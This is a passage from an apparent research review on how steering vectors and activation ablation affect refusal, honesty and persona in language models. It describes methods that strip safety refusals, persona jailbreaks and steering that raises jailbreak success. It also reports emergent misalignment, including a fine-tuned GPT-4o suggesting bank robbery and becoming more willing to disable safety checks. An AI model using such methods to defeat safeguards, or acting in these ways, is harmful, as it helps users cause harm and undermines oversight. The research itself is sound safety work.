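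Cutting the attention block to a quarter of its output produced fewer refusals than halving it (37%), and perplexity nearly doubled, so general damage probably outweighed the effect. Large terms that cancel are also common near a model's output, and the last attention block might restrain any confident prediction, not only refusals. The low rate of new refusals on harmless requests is evidence against this, but not conclusive. Kompella and Mahajan found the same pattern of opposed terms in Qwen3-30B-A3B (+10.2 and −10.2), but they think the sharp effect of weakening the opposing block, with little damage to the model, is specific to Sarvam-30B. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) similarly traced resistance to refusal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to a small fraction of attention heads.

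### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Many papers that appear to support competition show something weaker. Three claims are easy to run together:

- **Many directions:** several different vectors can change whether a model refuses.
- **Several causal routes:** separate computations can each produce refusal, so blocking one leaves another working.
- **Opposing routes:** two computations push the same reply in opposite directions at the same time.

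A model could have many directions and several routes that all push towards refusal, with nothing pushing against it. The Claude and Sarvam results are evidence about whether opposing routes exist, and the Llama result is weaker evidence. Most of the work on the geometry of refusal is about whether there are many directions or several routes.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, observed that chat models refuse harmful instructions far less often when researchers leave out the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt. They looked at harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, because harmfulness and refusal do not coincide in these mistakes.

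The activations for an accepted harmful instruction resembled those for other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but resembled those for other accepted instructions at the end of the prompt. Activations at the end of the instruction thus seem to encode whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the prompt whether the model will refuse. Taking a difference in means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. *HARC* (2026) extracts the same two directions from a different set of prompts.

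Adding either vector made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No". A vector that only pushed towards refusal would not change the answer to "Certainly", because compliant replies typically begin with that word.

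*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* concludes that the refusal vector leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, but its test supports this less well than it supports the other half of the result. A refusal vector may make "No" more likely whatever the model represents, which would hide a changed judgement. In a discussion of the paper, one of the researchers said that without the forced choice the model sometimes declines altogether and sometimes answers something like "No".

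Other results support the separation without relying on that test. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal largely intact. A detector built on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text, caught 17.8%.

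Internal signals can be separate without competing. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two chat models and found that harm features causally drive refusal features, so that a judgement of harm leads to refusal. The work on Sarvam-30B is consistent with this. The harm direction was almost perpendicular to the change that accompanies a refusal, yet adding it in a middle layer at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests that it had answered, compared with about 13% for a random vector of equal length. Adding the harm direction after layer 12 had little effect, which suggests that the model had already determined whether to refuse by then. A jailbreak that lowers refusal while leaving harmfulness high could be breaking the link between harm and refusal or strengthening an opposing signal, and these experiments cannot distinguish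 the two.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by training them instead of averaging activations. They adjusted a vector until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left replies to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search from single vectors to whole regions. A cone with basis vectors b₁ to b_N contains every combination

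r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

and they trained the basis so that any vector in the cone would control refusal. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, though more of the vectors failed as dimensions were added, especially in small models.

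A cone of refusal directions can exist even if the model has only one control for refusal. Suppose the later layers compute q = x₁ + x₂ from two coordinates, and the model refuses when q exceeds 4. A harmful prompt at (3, 3) gives q = 6. Ablating either coordinate leaves q = 3, and ablating any direction between them leaves q somewhere from 0 to 3. Ablating any of these directions stops the refusal, and adding any of them raises q, even though refusal depends only on q.

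Wollschläger and colleagues therefore asked whether their directions were independent. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one still weakened the other in later layers, so being perpendicular did not make them independent. They proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged across layers. Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still suppressed refusals far better than random vectors, though each new one worked less well than the last.

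In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these independent directions at once produced more successful jailbreaks, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce this gain. This is good evidence for several causal routes, though they may still combine into one final quantity, as the two coordinates do in the example. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The study provides no evidence of opposing signals, because the training kept only directions that strengthen refusal when added.

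Ablating the trained directions also did less damage to truthfulness. Ablating the difference in means cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 61.1% to 52.8%, while ablating the trained direction cut it to 56.7%. Across models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the trained directions. Some of the damage from ablating the difference-in-means vector therefore comes from other information in that vector, not from the loss of refusal.

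### Different ways of saying no

Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal. These covered hate speech and help with crime, but also requests that lack information, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat it as a person. The directions for these categories had cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of the directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together.

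Steering directions that produce the same refusal rate can differ in how they make the model refuse. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, the direction from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion, and some safety directions made it pass moral judgement. Joad and colleagues explain this with a core of features that all the categories share and a long tail of features specific to a few.

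The claim that the directions act as one control rests mainly on results at weaker steering strengths. At the strengths Joad and colleagues used for their main results, Gemma-2-9B refused 92 to 100% of prompts that called for refusal and 93 to 100% of harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Any vectors that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. When they varied the strength, the non-safety directions reached saturation slightly more gradually but followed the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. This is better evidence, and it supports the view that many directions share one control over whether the model refuses.

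In Gemma-2-9B, ablating a direction computed from a single category of prompts stopped at most about 14% of refusals in a mixed set, while ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories stopped 81%. A shared component is enough to explain this difference. Suppose each category's vector is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all parts equal in length and perpendicular to each other. Any two vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to what was observed. Each vector has a similarity of only 0.71 with the shared part, but their average has a similarity of 0.96 because the separate parts largely cancel. In Qwen-7B, though, ablating only the direction from wrongly refused harmless requests stopped 74% of refusals, so the categories are not all equally close to the shared component. That component may extend beyond safety, since *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of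 Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a direction common to refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety.

The five-dimensional cones can be consistent with the October 2026 study of steering dimensionality, in which Wang and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests need only one dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues counted how many perpendicular directions can each control refusal, whereas Wang and colleagues measured steering dimensionality, the number of directions that a researcher must use at once. A five-dimensional cone in which any one vector is enough would have a steering dimensionality of one. Wang and colleagues also scored a reply as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and remained coherent, so a vector could not score well by making the model incoherent.

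Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence for several causal routes is that ablating the safety directions had little effect on refusals the model was instructed to give. This result comes from two small models, with 50 test prompts per condition. It shows two routes to refusal but doesn't show a route that resists refusal.

### The disagreement over attention scores

The account of how refusal signals work in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on attention scores. But Cheng and colleagues found that freezing every attention score at its unsteered value reduced the effect of refusal steering by only about 9%. In the three models they studied, almost none of the most important connections led into queries or keys. If refusal signals usually worked this way, freezing the scores should have reduced the effect far more.

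The difference in task may explain much of this. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find one of two options in the prompt and copy its letter, and attention scores determine which option it copies. To refuse, it can begin "I'm sorry" whichever part of the request its heads attend to. A refusal signal could therefore change a multiple-choice answer through the attention scores, and an open reply mainly through the content that heads copy.

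The frozen-score experiment also does not show whether the scores contributed to the original refusal. On a harmful prompt, the unsteered scores already reflect any effect of the model's own refusal signal, so freezing them shows only that a steering vector can reverse a refusal without changing the scores again. The decisive experiment would be to freeze the scores in the harm-pressure task while subtracting the refuse-and-redirect feature. If Goel and colleagues are right, accuracy should stay near 48%.

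Opposition can arise without attention scores. In Gemma 2 2B, Cheng and colleagues found a head that worked against the steering. When they translated the vector's effect on this head into vocabulary words, the result made sense only after they reversed the sign, which produced words about harm. Other heads were adding harm-related content to push the model towards refusal, while this one was removing it. They attribute this to inefficiency, possibly because overlapping concepts force some heads to represent the opposite of what the vector is meant to add. If so, part of the opposition seen under steering is a by-product of the vector and would not occur without it.

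## The view that steering changes the character the model plays

On another view, a model's honesty and refusals depend on which character it is playing, whereas the accounts so far treat them as things the model computes directly. A language model first learns by predicting text from many kinds of writers and fictional characters, so it can continue a passage in the voice of a tutor, a liar or a crook. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that this stage, called pretraining, teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

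If this view is right, a vector that makes the Assistant lie does so by making the model write as a different character, and a character who lies freely would probably also help with a burglary. Honesty, refusal and compliance would then change together, even if their directions in activation space had little in common, because they are traits of one character. If the model instead had a separate control for each behaviour, we would have no reason to expect them to change together.

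### From a written description to a vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and applied them to traits such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the facts) and hallucination (making facts up). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the method. Researchers start with a plain description of the trait, turn it into two opposing instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it, and have the model answer the same questions under each. A judge model scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard replies that fail on either. They then average the model's activations over the tokens it wrote, and the persona vector is the average for replies that show the trait minus the average for replies that show its opposite. It therefore reflects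 the model's state while it is acting in character. The refusal vector of Arditi and colleagues comes from tokens before the reply, so it reflects how the model interprets the request.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four such vectors through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using snapshots published by the model's developers. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.3 to their final versions, yet they still steered the finished chat model towards the same traits. This fits the claim that later training draws on characters the model already has, but it fits the broad form of the single-control view equally well, since any vector with some component along the right direction should work.

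Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, measured how far steering shifted 53 traits in two models. On a judge's 100-point scale, their strongest steering raised 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, by an average of 21 points in Qwen3-8B and 11 points in gpt-oss-20b. Task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, rose by only 4 and 2 points, because both models already showed them without steering. Zeng and colleagues did not compare these gains with the effect of random vectors of equal length, so some of the increase may not be specific to the trait.

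They also added two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both weakened in 40. If each vector made the model play a complete character, adding two would rarely give a reply with both traits. The vectors look more like single traits from which a character can be assembled, which is a weaker claim than the character view needs.

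The trait "evil" in gpt-oss-20b is harder for this view to explain. The model refused to write the evil examples the recipe requires, so Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a version that someone else had retrained to be amoral. Adding it to the original model raised the average evil score to 62, but with a standard deviation of 44, and some replies were still refusals. These refusals began in the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which identified the content as becoming harmful and then changed course. A thoroughly evil character would not do that, so either the vector selected the character only some of the time or refusal is not part of the character.

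### A villain behind many kinds of bad behaviour

The best evidence that traits come in bundles comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained a little further) on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious replies to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports this effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user wanted money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. That suggestion makes sense if the model learned to write as a crook, but not if it only learned wrong facts about cars.

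To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the original GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of replies incoherent. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misbehaviour. Further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned replies in one copy to 0.1%, which looks more like switching back to an old character than relearning how to behave.

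Soligo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result without a dictionary of features, according to the OpenAI team's summary. They subtracted the average activation on aligned replies from the average on misaligned ones. Adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it from many misaligned models made them better behaved. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four open models with single features and induced misaligned replies at rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories of villains and domination, the kind of source the character view would predict.

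Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made only some kinds of bad behaviour more common. It raised the rate of illegal recommendations but not the rate of factual errors. A feature for sarcasm and satire did raise the rate of factual errors. The toxic persona feature also made the model more willing to disable safety checks and to invent facts about events after its training data ended, but no more likely to bluff when a question required tools that it lacked. A separate feature, most active on scenes in which one character deceives another, was the second most effective at increasing this bluffing. At least in GPT-4o, willingness to help with crime and willingness to deceive are partly separable, even among features that the researchers chose because they cause misalignment in general.

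### The default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located the Assistant among the other characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged the activations over each role's replies to get a vector for that role. The direction along which these role vectors differ most runs from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and the models' default replies lie almost at the consultant end. The Assistant axis is the average activation for default replies minus the average of the role vectors.

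When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that had built it. When they also steered it away from the Assistant, it said it came from São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant protected models against jailbreaks that assign them a harmful persona, which otherwise succeeded 65 to 89% of the time. The steered models mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing. For example, when they told Llama to be an eco-extremist and a user asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, the steered model proposed boycotts instead of sabotage. This is among the better evidence for the character view, because a vector that only made refusal more likely would have produced refusals.

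They then turned the axis into a safeguard. If v is the axis and τ is a typical value of the dot product h·v for the Assistant, activation capping changes an activation h only when it falls short of τ:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With a unit vector v and τ = 5, capping adds 2v to an activation with h·v = 3, which raises h·v to 5, and leaves an activation with h·v = 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping activations at several layers at once cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

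The axis measures how far a model is from the Assistant but gives little information about which character has replaced it. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across roles, a model's position on the axis in one reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next, which accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Moving a model away from the Assistant therefore makes bad behaviour possible but does not determine whether it occurs.

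### Who is asking, and who is answering

An earlier study, *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), concerned the character of the user. Llama 2 13B chat answered 39% of 100 requests, mostly harmful, that another model had reworded to sound less blatant. For each of several user traits, the researchers wrote yes-or-no questions in the user's voice and built a vector by contrasting the activations for the two answers. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user raised the response rate to 52%, while subtracting a vector for refusal itself raised it only to about 42%. They also used a method that has the model put its activations into words. With the "selfish" vector subtracted, the model attributed kinder motives to the user, such as wanting a thought experiment when the request was for misinformation.

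This suggests that a model can stop refusing because steering has changed how it represents the user. But the vectors for a selfish user and for refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.88 at that layer, so subtracting one largely subtracts the other. The comparison also overstates the user vector's relative effect, because the refusal vector was weak. The direction that Arditi and colleagues ablated has a much larger effect on refusals.

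Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered the model's own character. They extracted a "compliant" persona vector and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B while the model read 313 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The vector had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 to the refusal direction, so adding it did more than subtract refusal. But only 42% of the replies were real answers, and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate.

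Zhong and Li conclude that the persona gates refusal, mainly because projecting the persona direction out of the activation at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, while projecting out a random direction did not help. But they had added the persona vector at that same layer. Adding a multiple of a direction and then removing everything along it leaves the same activation as removing that direction from an unsteered model, so the test cancels the steering and shows that ordinary refusal does not need this component. Projection at layer 18 failed, as expected, because the vector had not yet been added. The results from later layers are more informative. Projection restored 86% of refusals at layer 22 but only 50% at layer 24, so by then the model had converted much of the steering's effect into activity along other directions.

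It is also doubtful that "compliant" describes a character. The questions that Zhong and Li used to extract the vector include requests for information without warnings or caveats, so the vector may encode little more than a habit of answering without objection.

A steering vector's effect can depend on the character the model is already playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the tasks that Gemma-3-27B chose by default, then steered the model with the probe's direction. When a prompt had given the model an evil persona, adding the vector made it more evil. When the model was playing the Assistant, the same vector changed its behaviour without measurably changing how evil it was. The model does seem to represent its character separately, as the view requires, but this vector amplified the preferences of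 a character that the prompt had chosen, so steering does not always select the character.

### A chatbot that says it is five

A small experiment by Isaac Kauvar, in the same August 2025 update as the work on harm pressure by Goel and colleagues, raises the question of how to score honesty when the speaker changes. Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks, though it answers correctly without that instruction. He traced the computation and found features for a child speaking and others for the Assistant role-playing on instruction. He then strengthened a single feature, apparently one for a child's speech, to three times its usual scale and asked "How old are you?" Claude normally answers that it is an AI made by Anthropic, but with the feature strengthened it answered "I'm 5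 years old!"

The answer is false, but it is dishonest only if the model still represented itself as Claude when it gave it. Even then, the model might have treated the exchange as fiction and been speaking as a character rather than making a claim of its own. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" is not lying, but the audience knows it is watching a play. Claude's user had asked a plain question and had no way of knowing that the answer might be fiction, so it could mislead them whatever the model represented.

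The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that many characters a model can play are too unstable to count as personas, because the model adopts no lasting profile when it plays them. A five-year-old character that exists for one sentence has few beliefs to compare with its answer. It makes more sense to compare the answer with what the model represents about itself, which Kauvar's experiment did not measure. One could check whether the features that normally accompany "I'm Claude" stay active, much as the "correct answer" feature did under harm pressure. Without that evidence, the answer is more likely role-play than a lie, since the steered feature comes from a child's way of speaking and nothing in the example points to an intention to mislead. Most of the steered falsehoods that researchers report as lies would benefit from the same check.

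### Saying one thing and doing another

On the character view, a steering vector that changes what a model says about itself should also change what it does, and vice versa, because both depend on the character. This should hold for traits other than honesty and refusal. For example, reckless people in stories usually talk and act recklessly, and a model that learned its characters from text should have learned this too.

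Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested the prediction on four open models. They measured behaviour with two games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for growing rewards and risks losing them by going too far. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one about personality and one about willingness to take risks. They applied each vector positively and negatively, at the same strength in both settings, and took the difference between the two results. They expressed this in standard deviations of the differences that random vectors produced, and counted only effects beyond 3.5.

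| Source of the vector | Typical effect on behaviour | Typical effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in the games | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 or 33.4, depending on the questionnaire |

Vectors built from descriptions, including one that followed the persona-vector recipe, changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations with games, even at up to eight times the standard strength. Vectors built from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but hardly changed questionnaire answers.

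Only the task instructions moved both self-report and behaviour, and much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve such confounding directions from the vectors, 32% of the behavioural effect remained, too little to distinguish from the effect of random vectors. The directions for self-report and behaviour were nearly perpendicular, and removing one set from the other left the latter's effect almost intact. The researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled, or as bold while it played safe, by adding a behaviour vector to a reversed self-report vector. This combination shifted self-report and behaviour in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

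The character view predicts nothing about steering if its defenders can choose a character to fit any result, since some character exists for every combination of talk and action. For example, they could say that the trait vectors did select a character, a boaster who talks about risks without taking them.

A better reply is that the games hardly involve a character. Choosing how many cards to turn over may depend mainly on arithmetic, and people's risk-taking also varies a great deal from one domain to another. The vectors derived from the model's own choices give this reply some support. They kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues switched to the other game, so they were not changing general boldness. But if these characters are based on people, one would still expect a loose connection between what they say and what they do, and the trait vectors showed none.

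The games also differ from refusal and lying. A chatbot refuses or lies by writing, so a vector that changes how a character talks may be enough to change how it acts. The risk study is therefore weaker evidence against the character view of refusal than against a general claim that steering changes a model's dispositions. A researcher could test the character view directly by asking a steered model whether it would help with a particular harmful request, then making the request in a separate conversation. For honesty, the researcher could ask whether the model would lie for an employer, then give it one of the MASK scenarios. If the character view is right, the model's answers should predict its conduct under every vector that works.

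Training may also link a character's traits more tightly than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that models fine-tuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Emergent misalignment was also found in fine-tuned models, where training adjusts the whole network, and the persona features were discovered because fine-tuning had strengthened several of them together. Defenders of this view can fairly claim that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. That claim is harder to defend for a single vector added at one layer, which in the risk study changed how the character described itself but not how it behaved.

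## The view that steering mostly disturbs the model

The accounts so far all assume that a steering vector acts on something in the model that matches the vector's name, whether a control, a signal or a character. Sceptics argue that almost any edit to the activations can disrupt a trained behaviour such as refusal, so a changed reply shows only that the edit disturbed the model and need not reveal a pathway for the named behaviour.

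Sceptics argue that a disturbance's apparent effect depends on how the model behaved before it. If a chat model refuses every harmful request in a test, its score can change only if it complies with some of them, so even a random disturbance that changes the score will look like a jailbreak. Similarly, a factual question in an honesty test has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a disturbance that changes a right answer will almost always produce a false one. A disturbance can also increase refusals if the model starts out answering some harmful requests. In Kompella and Mahajan's experiment, random vectors made Sarvam-30B refuse some that it had previously answered.

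Refusal is also easy to disrupt because it depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines vectors built from harmless data for everyday purposes, such as making a model more compliant or making it write in a fixed data format. These vectors made jailbreaks substantially more successful. They made the usual opening phrases of a refusal less probable and moved the activations of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones.

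### Random vectors and harmless features

The best evidence for this view comes from steering with random vectors, which are chosen without regard to meaning. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1 families. They tested them on 100 harmful requests in ten categories, all of which the unsteered models refused. Random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1 and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests, the rate was 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's rate was 13% for requests involving fraud or deception but only 0.1% for sexual content.

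Steering did not break the model that gave these replies. At the strength used for the averages, Llama's accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by less than 1%. The judge model was told to count incoherent replies as safe, so gibberish could not raise the rate. When people checked 100 replies the judge had labelled harmful, they agreed with 94 of the labels. They did not check replies it had labelled safe, so the judge may also have missed some harmful ones.

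Korznikov and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, whose directions, unlike random ones, have meanings. The average was again 4.6%, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the two kinds of vector were added at different layers. In a direct comparison on a single request, features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random vectors. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one request and 353 with at least five. The most disruptive features had harmless-sounding labels, including one for a class of auxiliary verbs. A feature that worked on requests in one category usually failed on those in another, so testing features on a few sample requests would not identify the dangerous ones.

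A disturbance of this size cannot explain the largest steering effects. Ablating the refusal direction removes most refusals in many models, and the "compliant" persona vector removed nearly all of them in Llama-3.1-8B. But such a disturbance could easily account for effects of a few points. For instance, subtracting the refusal vector that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used raised the share of requests the model answered by only about 3 points. Without a comparison with random vectors, a rise that small gives almost no evidence about a refusal pathway.

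### Overlap with the refusal direction

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the harmful vectors happened to point partly away from refusal, which would be consistent with a single control for refusal. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, close to what two unrelated directions would have. The researchers rejected overlap as the main explanation and suggested that steering interferes with the nonlinear computations that produce refusal.

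Small cosines alone are not conclusive, because a long push can still move an activation some way along a direction it barely overlaps with. The signs of the cosines are more informative. Among seven of the most harmful features, four pointed very slightly towards refusal, so adding them should have made refusal more likely. Yet one of those four broke the most requests (35 of 100).

Of the features tested, 18% released none of the 100 harmful requests, which fits neither of two extreme explanations. If refusal depended only on one linear quantity q, a vector that raised q could not release any harmful request. Arbitrary features should raise q about as often as they lower it, so about half of them should release nothing. If instead all features were equally disruptive and differed only by luck, a feature that releases 4.6 of 100 requests on average would release none at most 0.954¹⁰⁰ of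 the time, or about 1%. Some directions are much more disruptive than others, but too many features release something for refusal to depend on q alone, unless most features happen to lower q.

Adding almost any long vector to an activation could weaken refusal, because most language models rescale activations to a standard length before each block reads them. Suppose an activation has length 5 and its component along the refusal direction is 3, or 60% of its length. Adding a vector of length 12 at right angles to both the activation and the refusal direction makes the total length 13. The refusal component is still 3, but that is now only 23% of the length, so it is smaller after rescaling. Korznikov and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can only be a partial one, because equally long vectors differed so much in their effects.

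*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, March 2026) seems to contradict them. Li and colleagues found that overlap with the refusal direction predicts the side effects of steering very well. They built difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none explicitly about refusal, and added them to six models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. On plain harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies usually moved by less than 15 points. When they combined steering with simple jailbreak prompts, the share rose by up to 57 points for some vectors and fell by up to 50 for others.

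For each vector, they measured how steeply the success rate of one of these jailbreaks rose with steering strength, and compared this slope with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine accounted for 85 to 91% of the variation in slope. Vectors pointing away from refusal made jailbreaks succeed more often, and vectors pointing towards it less often. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, the cosine explained almost none of the variation. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because the reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model and this jailbreak showed the clearest effect of those tested.

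The vectors also changed replies to harmless requests in the direction predicted by their overlap with refusal. In the Qwen models, a self-awareness vector that points away from refusal reduced mistaken refusals, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, sharply increased them. Damage to the model alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, partly because they measured different things. The slope is based on the difference between steering along a vector and steering in the opposite direction:

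slope = [success rate with +v − success rate with −v] / (difference in strength)

Suppose adding v raises jailbreak success by 30 points and subtracting it raises it by 20. The slope reflects only the 10-point difference, not the 20 points that both changes share. A general disturbance would affect both, so it largely disappears from the slope. The random-vector experiments, in contrast, average over directions, which cancels much of the effect that depends on sign and leaves the general disturbance. Korznikov and colleagues' vectors also had cosines so close to zero that overlap could predict little.

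Overlap does not fully explain the side effect in the March study either. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from each vector before adding it, the average size of the side effect fell by only about 15 to 25% in the five larger models, and by 11% in Qwen 3B. A quantity can predict an effect without causing most of it. Suppose the part of each vector that affects refusal is spread equally over five perpendicular directions, so that all five amounts rise and fall together. Any one of them would predict the side effect perfectly, but removing it would cut the effect by only a fifth. Li, Fastowski and colleagues similarly suggest that refusal involves several directions, and that later layers may rebuild the component they removed.

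### Training the side effect out of a vector

If the side effect were an unavoidable cost of pushing the model, no adjustment of the vector could remove it while keeping the vector's length and intended effect. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, published in August, found an adjustment that mostly does. They look for a unit vector u such that removing the component along u makes the steering vector v safer:

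v* = v − (v·u) u, rescaled to the length of v

Training starts from a random u and improves it by comparing model outputs. On harmful prompts, the model steered with v* should give typical refusal words at least as much probability as the unsteered model does. On prompts about the steered trait, its outputs should stay close to those the original vector produces. On harmless prompts, refusal words should not become more likely. Li and Kasneci treat the first requirement as the goal and the other two as constraints. Each constraint has a weight that grows while the model violates it and shrinks while the model meets it, so nobody has to set the balance by hand.

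They tested the method on three models with vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), the traits that responded most strongly to steering. The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests across plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not used in training.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
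|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The adjusted vectors kept on average 88% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly more than 100% in the other two models. The models still rarely refused ordinary requests, and their refusal rate on requests that only sound dangerous rose by at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. Removing the known refusal direction helped much less, particularly in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. That agrees with the March result.

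Two vectors of the same length, with nearly the same intended effect, had very different effects on safety. This is strong evidence against the broadest sceptical claim, because the side effect depends on more than the vector's length. But the result does not show that training simply removed a harmful component. In both Qwen models, harmful requests succeeded less often with the adjusted vectors than with no steering. The training objective rewards adding refusal as well as restoring it, so the adjusted vector may partly offset a disturbance by pushing towards refusal on harmful prompts.

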